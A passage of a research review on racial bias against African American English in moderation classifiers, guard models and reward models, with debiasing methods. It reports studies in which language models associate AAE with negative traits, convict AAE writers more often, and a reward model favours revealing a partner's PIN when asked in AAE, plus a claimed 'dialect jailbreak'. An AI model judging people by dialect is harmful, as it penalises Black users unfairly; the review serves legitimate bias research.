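A threshold affects only the upper end of each curve, where a small shift changes the number of posts by a large factor. A website that raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares nearly all of the people whose harmless posts it used to flag, but AAE speakers make up a larger share of those it still wrongly flags. Its operator would think the problem had got worse if they looked only at the ratio, or had almost disappeared if they looked only at the number of wrong flags.

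The invented curves are smoother than real scores, and the ratio may not always rise with the threshold. The example still shows why readers can't treat a result like Ghimire's 1.8 as a removal rate. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

### Evidence from live platforms

Tests with public data can't show what a platform does to its own users' posts. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed account from inside a platform. It reports an audit of one of Twitter's English-language models, which scored tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning unpleasant content that doesn't break the rules. If a tweet scored above a threshold, Twitter stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow its author. Twitter also used the model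 to help order replies and decide when to ask users to reconsider a tweet, but not to remove tweets.

Yee and colleagues collected tweets that human annotators had reviewed and identified those the model had wrongly penalised. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict these mistakes from the words in each tweet. The 350 words that best predicted a mistake included "black", "white", "racist", the n-word and "ass", which Yee and colleagues note has a grammatical use in AAE. The list also included politicians' names and words such as "conservative" and "socialist".

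The n-word could rank highly on the list even if most penalised tweets containing it were abusive, as long as mistakes were more common with it than in tweets generally. To measure how serious the problem was, the team calculated the chance that an abusive tweet without a given word scored higher than an acceptable tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst words was 0.317, so the model was much more likely to rank acceptable tweets above abusive ones for some words than for others. Adding about 46,000 tweets that contained the affected words to the training data reduced the gap to 0.264, but the model improved on some words and got worse on others.

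This is direct evidence that a working system penalised harmless tweets with words linked to Black speech and to discussions of racism. It doesn't show how often the system penalised Black users, because Yee and colleagues deliberately used no race labels or dialect estimator. They also treated the annotators' judgments as correct, though they acknowledged that these were probably biased, especially for AAE and reclaimed slurs.

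Facebook compared users by race but never published the results. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) cites a press report on research inside the company in 2019, which found that a proposed automated system for Instagram would be 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers reportedly halted the research and later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias. The figure is secondhand, and it doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken Instagram's rules.

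Haimson and colleagues asked 909 Americans, 250 of them Black, whether a social media site had taken down their content or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Black participants, transgender participants and political conservatives reported more removals than others. In a follow-up survey, Black participants were especially likely to describe losing posts about racism or racial justice.

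Participants reported these removals themselves, and Haimson and colleagues could not check the reports against the platforms' records. The question also combines removals with objections, so a group could report more removals either because platforms removed more of its posts or because its members objected more often. The count alone can't establish unfairness, since conservatives also reported more removals. Based on participants' own descriptions, Haimson and colleagues judged that the conservatives' posts had often broken rules on misinformation or hate speech, while Black and transgender participants' posts more often followed the rules or fell into grey areas.

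Real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform support part of what the Black participants described. Five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts about being targets of racism as toxic, and human users disproportionately flagged them too. In an experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed had a worse view of the community and their place in it afterwards. The topic of the posts triggered the flags, so a classifier could make these mistakes without reacting to dialect.

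### Abuse that classifiers miss

The same systems often fail to catch abuse aimed at Black people. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the two classifiers with a "racism" label almost never used it, partly because most of the racist tweets in their training data attacked Muslims. The two spellings of the n-word appeared in only 4 and 10 tweets across both datasets. A classifier trained on this data would have little chance to learn to recognize anti-Black abuse.

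The other classifiers often missed abuse, even in test data similar to their training data. The Golbeck classifier missed 81% of harassing tweets, the Founta classifier 58% of hateful tweets and the Davidson classifier 47% of hate speech. A tweet counts as missed if it did not receive the exact label, so the Founta and Davidson classifiers may have flagged some of these tweets as abusive or offensive. The results cover all kinds of abuse and don't show whether Black targets were worse off than others.

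Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services also missed implicit hate speech, which contains no slur and may not name its target. One example in their paper is the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, which is openly racist but contains no swear word, slur or name of a racial group for a classifier to detect. The misses were worst for hate aimed at LGBTQIA+ people, so these results don't show that Black users fared worse than every other group.

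A service that relies on words can therefore make both mistakes in a single exchange. Haimson and colleagues recount how Carolyn Wysinger, an activist and podcast host, wrote a critical reply to a racist post on Facebook. Facebook removed her reply as hate speech and warned her of a heavier penalty if she posted it again.

Wrong flags can also make real abuse harder to find. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black LGBT people and Black disabled people face harassment from both inside and outside the Black community. Some of that harassment is in AAE. One of their classifiers labelled 19.9% of AAE tweets abusive. If only 3% of the tweets were actually abusive, a moderator who checked every flagged tweet would find abuse in at most 15% of them, and might reasonably stop taking the flags seriously.

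Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Centering the Margins*, tested Perspective and two other models on about 20,600 comments from news sites. Average squared errors were up to 70.4% larger for comments that discussed an unusual group or combination of groups than for other comments, and the models did especially badly on severe toxicity and attacks on identity. A squared error is the same size whether a score is too high or too low, so this result doesn't show whether the models missed abuse or wrongly flagged harmless comments. But it suggests that an audit with one category for all Black people could overlook those for whom the models are least accurate.

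### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they identify Black authors in different ways. Suppose a classifier flags posts in AAE twice as often as other posts and otherwise treats everyone alike. If 40% of Black authors' posts and none of white authors' posts are in AAE, the classifier flags Black authors' posts 1.4 times as often as white authors'. A study that sorts posts by dialect will correctly report a ratio of 2, and one that sorts them by authors' self-reported race will correctly report 1.4.

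Sap and colleagues also found a smaller gap when they sorted tweets by authors' stated race than by estimated dialect. Choosing only tweets or users that a dialect estimator scores above 80% raises the ratio further, because it leaves out the many people whose writing mixes dialects. Davidson and colleagues also concede that their gaps could have been enlarged because the estimator and the classifier used some of the same words.

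Huang and colleagues' photo labels avoid that overlap, but for the reasons given earlier, their results neither confirm nor contradict a penalty for Black authors. Hartmann and colleagues and Raman and colleagues sorted posts by the people discussed in them, so their results can't show whether a Black author's post about the weather is more likely to be removed.

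## What changes when a language model does the moderating?

A site that moderates with a language model can give the model its written rules and a post, and the model returns a decision. The site no longer needs annotators to label thousands of posts for its own classifier, but racial bias can still come from the model's earlier training. That training uses an enormous amount of web text and people's ratings of the model's answers, and the model can acquire negative associations with African American English (AAE) from both.

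### From labelled posts to written policies

Perspective, the best-known classifier trained on labelled comments, closes on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times had built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, says demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved. The company offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

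Perspective's closure leaves some questions about racial bias unanswered. Researchers could show that Perspective over-flagged AAE, but Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so nobody outside the company could find out why. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it treated different dialects in those texts.

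Guard models are taking Perspective's place. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to decide whether text breaks a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard are built for this, and a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can do the same job with the policy in its prompt.

ShieldGemma shows how a written rule becomes a score. Its input contains the post, a policy (for example, one against hate speech) and a question about whether the post violates the policy. The model computes a number z for each word that could come next, and the score compares the numbers for "Yes" and "No":

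score = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

The log-odds of a violation are therefore z_Yes − z_No, so anything in the input that changes this difference changes the score. If writing a post in AAE increased the difference, a borderline post could cross the threshold, as it could with a classifier trained on biased labels.

The advantage of this design is that a site can change its rules by editing a paragraph. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this also lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Guard models also still rely partly on labels. Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma to evaluate content against policies, and WildGuard's training examples were sorted into 13 kinds of harm, so biased labels can still affect both.

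### How much AAE do the models read?

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAE there is in 12 open collections of pretraining text, from which a language model first learns to predict words. They used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator to count the documents for which AAE was the most likely variety. These made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.007% of the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

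Filters explain part of the shortage. C4, a collection of web pages, has two versions, one filtered with a block list of forbidden words and one without that filter. The block list reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It reduced the documents classed as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, almost five times the overall rate.

That ratio may not hold for everyday AAE, because the estimator works poorly on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of AAE in only 45% of the texts scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The block list probably removed some song lyrics with a lot of swearing, but it also changed the grammar of the remaining text. The missing "is" was the most common AAE feature before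 filtering and far less common afterwards.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters that developers use to select text by language, toxicity or quality. Most were more likely to keep white-aligned English than AAE, especially in social media posts and lyrics. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed research that used Perspective and found 29 papers that filtered pretraining text with it. They note that Google and DeepMind have reported doing so. Even after Perspective has closed, the harmless AAE it wrongly flagged will be missing from the text these models were trained on.

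### What does preference training reward?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Many first build a reward model, which learns from these preferences to score answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. If the reward model scores AAE poorly, the language model can learn to do the same.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to convert the prompts and answers into AAE and repeated the test. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but an answer containing a PIN when it was "What my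 partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also gave the machine-converted AAE answers lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the SAE version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Much of the gap on the converted answers may therefore be a reaction to clumsy conversion, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one conversion method at only 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which these models are not trained to score. Mire and colleagues have good evidence that reward models handle machine-converted AAE badly, but much weaker evidence that they penalise AAE written by people.

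### Judgments from dialect alone

The best-known evidence of prejudice in the finished models comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings of speech in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers' character. It replaced the recordings with 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "am" instead of "be". The prompts never mentioned race.

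They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x, an AAE tweet a and its translation s, the comparison is

log P(x | a) − log P(x | s)

A positive average across the pairs means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Because translation removes the differences in topic between real posts, Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, and the results were broadly the same.

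The study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "stupid", "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant". Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general dislike of non-standard writing can't fully explain it.

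The adjectives came from surveys, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English (AAE) most resembled the answers from the 1930s and were even less favourable, but their explicit descriptions of African Americans were more favourable than the answers in any of the surveys. The comparison between people and models is not quite fair, because the survey participants knew they were describing a racial group, while the models were completing sentences about an unnamed speaker. Comparing the models' associations with AAE to their explicit descriptions of African Americans avoids this problem.

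Preference training seems to have widened the gap between the models' stated views and their associations with AAE. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of stated views rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of the associations with AAE hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. A company that checks its moderation model only with posts that name racial groups could therefore miss a penalty for dialect. Larger models also predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so training models on more AAE may not remove the prejudice.

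Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the associations could affect decisions by inventing trials in which the only evidence was a single tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in SAE. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who wrote in AAE and 22.8% of those who wrote in SAE. These trials don't resemble real ones, and none of the tests involved moderation. Törnberg's test with matched messages is closer to moderation because the models had to judge whether each message was toxic, and nearly all of them penalised AAE.

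### Newer models

Later experiments complicate these findings. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) applied the matched-guise method to ten open models, using 260 sentences and adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAE than after SAE. That is only modestly more than the change from a trivial substitution, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. But all ten models associated AAE with more negative adjectives for roommates, and nine did so for neighbours.

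Some of this effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the text. They predicted AAE much less accurately than SAE, with an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 243 compared with 71. For roommates, AAE also made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable, which a stereotype alone does not easily explain. Nigerian Standard English, which the models predicted even more easily than SAE, received fewer negative adjectives than SAE, while Nigerian Pidgin received more. A simple reaction to Black speakers would not produce that difference. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made the standard variety especially easy to predict.

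Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 tweet pairs for 12 traits on a scale of 1 to 5. The models rated the AAE versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap was larger when a model saw both versions together, although this increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Most moderation systems score posts one at a time and would avoid this increase, but a model that ranks a queue of reports for human reviewers has to compare them.

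When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect in their prompts, the ratings of AAE got even worse. Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named African Americans as a group, and the models described them positively. These results seem to conflict, but safety training may have covered prompts that name the group and missed those that name the dialect. If so, adding "this post is in AAE" to a moderation prompt could backfire.

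In the sentiment test from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Llama 3.1 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet different labels in 53% of pairs, compared with 15% for Gemma 3. Llama's figure greatly overstates the effect of dialect, because the published rates imply that Llama also gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet nearly half the time. Gemma did so less than 3% of the time, so its lower figure is better evidence that dialect affects the labels.

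Gemma 3 also seemed to be an exception to the models' tendency to continue AAE text in SAE. It chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time in the main test but only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of tweets, so the main test result isn't reliable evidence of improvement. Across all six models, double negatives such as "ain't nobody" strengthened the preference for SAE the most.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of dialect and stated identity. They asked two models to complete 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The user either claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive, or gave no description and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE. Qwen3-VL never refused. Gemma 3 gave evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, to 630 requests from the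 user who said he was Black, 116 with the instruction in AAE, and 95 with the plain SAE instruction.

Haq and Saldías call the low number for AAE a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypassed the model's safety training. But Gemma was slightly more evasive with AAE than with plain SAE, so AAE avoided the added evasiveness that came with a personal description but did not make Gemma more willing to answer than plain SAE did. The descriptions of white and Singaporean users together drew another 848 evasive replies, which suggests that Gemma reacted to any description and most strongly to a Black one. The AAE result also depends on a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", followed by a fragment in SAE. The more useful finding for moderation is that stated race changed the model's behaviour far more than dialect did. A system that gives the model an author's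 profile along with the post could introduce a bias that the post alone would not.

### Reclaimed slurs under a written policy

The wording of the policy can also affect how a model treats racial language. Llama Guard 3's rule on hate covers content that demeans people because of characteristics such as race, so a friendly use of the n-word between Black users should be allowed. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, so a literal reading could forbid the same use.

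Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether systems can tell such uses apart. They took 300 posts from the corpus that Chance and colleagues had built, with 100 posts each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and the b-word. At least five members of the community concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and the majority decided the correct answer. Chance and Chang compared these answers with the output of four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, and included Perspective as an older baseline. Since the systems return different things, they had to translate some of the outputs:

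| System | Output | Counted as derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildLlama | A label for the slur | "Derogatory" |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | A label for the slur, and separate hate and harassment scores | "Derogatory" |
| ShieldGemma | Probability that the post breaks the policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a type of hazard | Unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request is harmful | Harmful |
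| Perspective | Identity attack score | Above 0.7 |

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of posts on which a system agrees with the majority and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Across all 300 posts, kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the best result was Llama 3.1's 0.04.

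Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, along with nearly every derogatory use. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. Omni-Moderation made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory posts containing the b-word a hate score close to zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that share of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

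### How far can these results be trusted?

The low agreement on the n-word partly reflects the labels. The annotators barely agreed with one another about this word, as Chance and colleagues had found, so a different group could have produced different majorities, and even a system that understood the posts perfectly might have scored low. The negative scores also can't show that the systems did worse than random guessing, because with 100 posts a kappa near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 in either direction. Nearly half of the 300 posts come from DynaHate, a dataset for which people wrote examples to fool a classifier, so ordinary posts may be easier.

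The annotators also had instructions to suppose that the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, but the models' basic prompt didn't include this instruction. The same slur can be friendly from one speaker and an attack from another, so "derogatory" may have been a reasonable answer without information about the speaker. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models misunderstand reclaimed language, but it is still relevant to platforms because real moderation systems often lack this information too.

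Treating safety flags as judgments about slurs can also mislead, because Llama Guard could flag a post for a threat even if the slur in it was friendly. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, and these posts were not requests. It flagged every reclaimed slur, which is a good reason not to use it on social media posts but little evidence of how well it does its intended job. Chance and Chang acknowledge these mismatches. Their results for Omni-Moderation are harder to interpret, because they describe it as a service that returns scores but also report written explanations from it. The labels may not match what OpenAI's customers receive.

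All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how models released in 2026 perform. A better model would still have some of the problems, because it can't determine a speaker's identity from a post that doesn't reveal it.

### What definitions in the prompt changed

Chance and Chang's second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume an in-group author. It improved results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Because the definitions and the instruction were in the same prompt, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

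The models' explanations changed more clearly than their decisions. The models began to repeat the prompt's vocabulary, whichever label they gave. "Reclamatory" had appeared in none of the earlier explanations, but it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. A moderator who reads such an explanation might think the model has applied the policy carefully when it has mostly repeated its wording.

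Chance and Chang couldn't test definitions on WildGuard because its output has no place for them. They also treated Llama Guard 3's policy as fixed. But Hartmann and colleagues describe Llama Guard as taking its definition from the prompt, so a site might be able to improve its results by rewriting the policy.

ShieldGemma provides the cleanest test of policy wording, because Chance and Chang changed only its hate speech policy, adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines how many reclaimed uses a system recognises with how often it is right when it calls a use reclaimed. The new score was still below the 0.74 that a system would have scored on these posts by never flagging anything.

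The scores show why F1 rose. The exemption lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma became more lenient towards posts containing the word without getting much better at telling solidarity from abuse. A platform that adopted this exemption would wrongly remove fewer posts by Black users but leave up more racist posts.

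## Can racial information be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can make a moderation classifier react less to AAE, but the methods tested so far leave some of the bias in place, and several also make the classifier worse at finding abuse. In tests on moderation data, most of which date from 2020 and 2021, even the best method lowered the false positive rate for AAE by only about four percentage points. Developers can change the labels, the training data, the classifier's representation, the post itself or the threshold, and the right choice depends on where the bias came from.

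### Correcting the labels

If annotators wrongly marked harmless AAE posts as offensive, the obvious remedy is to correct the labels. Annotators are less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when they know its dialect, but relabelling a whole dataset is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues tried an automatic method on the Founta dataset. They gave GPT-3 four examples of AAE translated into white-aligned English and had it translate the dataset's AAE tweets. They then changed a tweet's toxic label if a classifier rated the translation harmless, which affected 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets (12%).

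They then compared a classifier trained on the new labels with classifiers trained in other ways on the original labels. In the table, F1 measures how well a classifier identifies toxic tweets. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, each classifier flagged tweets by Black authors than tweets by white authors. It is based on 12,000 tweets from Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's dataset, in which users had stated their race.

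| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE | F1 | Flag gap by stated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 92.3 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble that accounts for dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 92.2 | 5.0 |
| Third left by the AFLite filter | 16.8% | 91.9 | 4.3 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 5.3 |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 91.9 | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 91.6 | 3.7 |

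Relabelling did best on both measures of bias and lowered F1 by less than one point. That loss may not be real, because the test labels share the annotators' bias.

The improvement for Black authors is less certain. If Black participants wrote tweets in proportion to their numbers, the sample had about 1,100 of their tweets. The share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6%, a difference of only about 20 tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining flags were mistakes.

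Automatic relabelling also introduces new errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong and taught the classifier to accept toxic tweets. GPT-3 also translated the n-word as "guy" in a tweet about someone who "needs anger management". That translation may be right when the word is used in a friendly way, but it would hide the racism in an attack.

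Zhou and colleagues warned against using their method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE. Developers could now repeat the experiment with a much better translator. Nearly all the models in Törnberg's test were too harsh when they labeled AAE directly. Translating the text first has an advantage over direct labeling because the model that judges toxicity receives only the translation, which has less dialect to affect its rating.

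### Filtering and reweighting the data

Another approach keeps the labels and changes which examples the classifier learns from. The two filters in the table are based on the assumption that a classifier can often solve easy examples with a shortcut, such as relying on a swear word or a sign of dialect. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. DataMaps tracks how confident a classifier is in each tweet's label during training, and developers can then keep only the hard tweets.

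Training on the hardest third of the data cut the false positive rate for AAE by 3.1 points without lowering F1. But it barely changed the gap between Black and white authors, and training on a random third reduced that gap slightly more. A developer who checked only the original test data would have thought the filter worked much better than it did on new tweets.

The ensemble method in the table trains two models together. One receives only the estimated probabilities of each dialect, and the other receives the full text. Because the first model already accounts for whatever dialect predicts, the second gains little from learning it too. The developer then discards the first model. The method barely reduced either measure of bias.

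Zhou and colleagues also used an ensemble to reduce reliance on swear words, slurs and neutral mentions of minorities. The false positive rate for tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 44.6%, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 86.9. These words are often evidence of abuse, which a classifier loses if it ignores them. That could seriously harm Black users, because the n-word is a cue for anti-Black abuse as well as a common source of false positives.

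The experiment provides little evidence about reclaimed slurs, though. The published error rates imply that the test data had only 14 acceptable tweets with slurs or similar terms, and the number wrongly flagged fell from 12 to 10. Losing a cue also helped the ensembles do better than the original classifier on 3,000 hand-written sentences, but no classifier did well on them. The toxic examples in this set, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", contained hardly any swear words.

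Reweighting keeps every tweet but makes some count more in training. *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) identifies pairs of words that strongly predict one label. If a pair appears mostly in offensive tweets, the method gives more weight to the acceptable tweets that contain it. It multiplies each tweet's loss by 1 + α, choosing the values of α that make word pairs least predictive overall.

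On the Davidson dataset, this reduced the average probability of an "offensive" label from 36.0% to 19.3% for AAE tweets and from 14.3% to 10.6% for white-aligned ones. The ratio between the groups fell from 2.5 to 1.8, and F1 fell from 91 to 86. On a dataset labelled for racism and sexism, the ratio for "sexism" also fell, from 2.9 to 2.6, but the probability for AAE tweets rose from 16.2% to 23.5%. The gap between the groups widened in percentage points, so the result was worse despite the lower ratio.

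In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) report work from 2020 in which the success of simple remedies depended heavily on how they built the training data. That makes sense because filtering and reweighting can only use a dataset's existing labels. They suit datasets with enough correctly labeled harmless AAE, and can do little if annotators marked nearly all the AAE as toxic.

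### Training against an adversary

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to remove dialect from the classifier's representation. Their model has an encoder H, a classifier C that predicts abuse and an adversary D that predicts whether a tweet is in African American English (AAE). In the first phase, they train the encoder and classifier to minimise the loss L(C(H(x)), y), where x is the tweet and y its label.

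The second phase alternates between two steps. First, the adversary learns to recognise the dialect z by minimising L(D(H(x)), z). Then the encoder and classifier minimise

αL(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α)L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

The target of 0.5 rewards the encoder when the adversary can only guess at even odds. This is more sensible than rewarding every wrong guess, because an adversary that is always wrong has still detected the dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so confusing the adversary has 19 times the weight of detecting abuse.

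| Training data | AAE tweets tested | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta test data | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett and colleagues' corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson test data | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett and colleagues' corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

(These rates are for the "abusive" or "offensive" label. The tests on Blodgett and colleagues' corpus assume that every tweet was harmless.)

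Xia and colleagues reduced the false positive rate on the Founta data by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points, which they describe as percent. The relative reduction was 13% to 16%. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%.

The method failed on the Davidson data, where 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set had a toxic label. That left only 49 tweets for measuring false positives, so the increase in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% represents about two tweets. The slight increase on the much larger Blodgett sample is better evidence that the method didn't help.

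Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE, so even their results on the Founta data don't show that the classifier treated the dialects more equally. A classifier that flagged less text in every dialect could produce the same improvement. They also couldn't remove dialect information completely. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about 10 points before the classifier's own accuracy collapsed, and Elazar and Goldberg had already shown that a weak adversary can make a representation appear to contain less demographic information than it does.

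### Deleting dialect from a representation

Linear erasure avoids the contest with an adversary by editing the representation after training. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which begins by training a linear classifier to predict dialect. This classifier relies on one direction w, and INLP deletes that direction from each representation x:

x′ = x − (⟨w, x⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩)w

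It then trains a new classifier on what remains, deletes that classifier's direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the larger group.

*Null It Out* tested using INLP to remove racial information from a sentiment classifier for AAE and SAE tweets. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier recognises a sentiment correctly. When each sentiment had equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 80% of the sad ones in SAE, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

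Some of the lost accuracy may have come from guessing sentiment by dialect, which a fair classifier shouldn't do. But 67% is well below the 75% that INLP reached on balanced data, so the deletion probably damaged useful information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shrinks the representation, eventually to zero if the projections continue, and proposes a non-linear alternative.

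*LEACE* (2023) needs only one deletion for an attribute with two groups. It rests on a proof that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when both groups have the same average representation:

E[X | AAE] = E[X | SAE]

A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average representation. If the averages are equal, the predictor gives both groups the same output on average, and variation around that average can't reduce the loss. The proof covers convex losses, including cross-entropy. *LEACE* makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations.

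Dialect can be easy to detect even when a representation has the same average for both dialects. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 0.18 for every harmless SAE post. It is 0.9 for 10% of harmless AAE posts and 0.1 for the rest, so their average is also 0.18. A non-linear model can identify the dialect of each of these posts by checking whether the number is exactly 0.18. If a platform used the number as its toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.8, it would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless AAE posts and none of the harmless SAE posts.

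Real representations can contain hidden information in the same way. After INLP removed gender from a set of word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still identified it 85.0% of the time. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can prevent every non-linear model from recovering such information without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

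Retraining can also undo some of the benefit. When *LEACE* deleted gender from representations of people's biographies, the gap between men and women in a profession classifier fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers retrained the classifier's last layer on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

### When erasure conflicts with the labels

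*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that when labels correlate with an attribute, erasing the attribute also makes a linear classifier score the groups differently on posts with the same label. Let β be the rate of offensive labels among AAE posts minus the rate among SAE posts, and let d be the classifier's average score for offensive posts minus its average for acceptable posts. If d is the same in both dialects, erasing dialect across the whole dataset makes AAE posts score βd lower, on average, than SAE posts with the same label.

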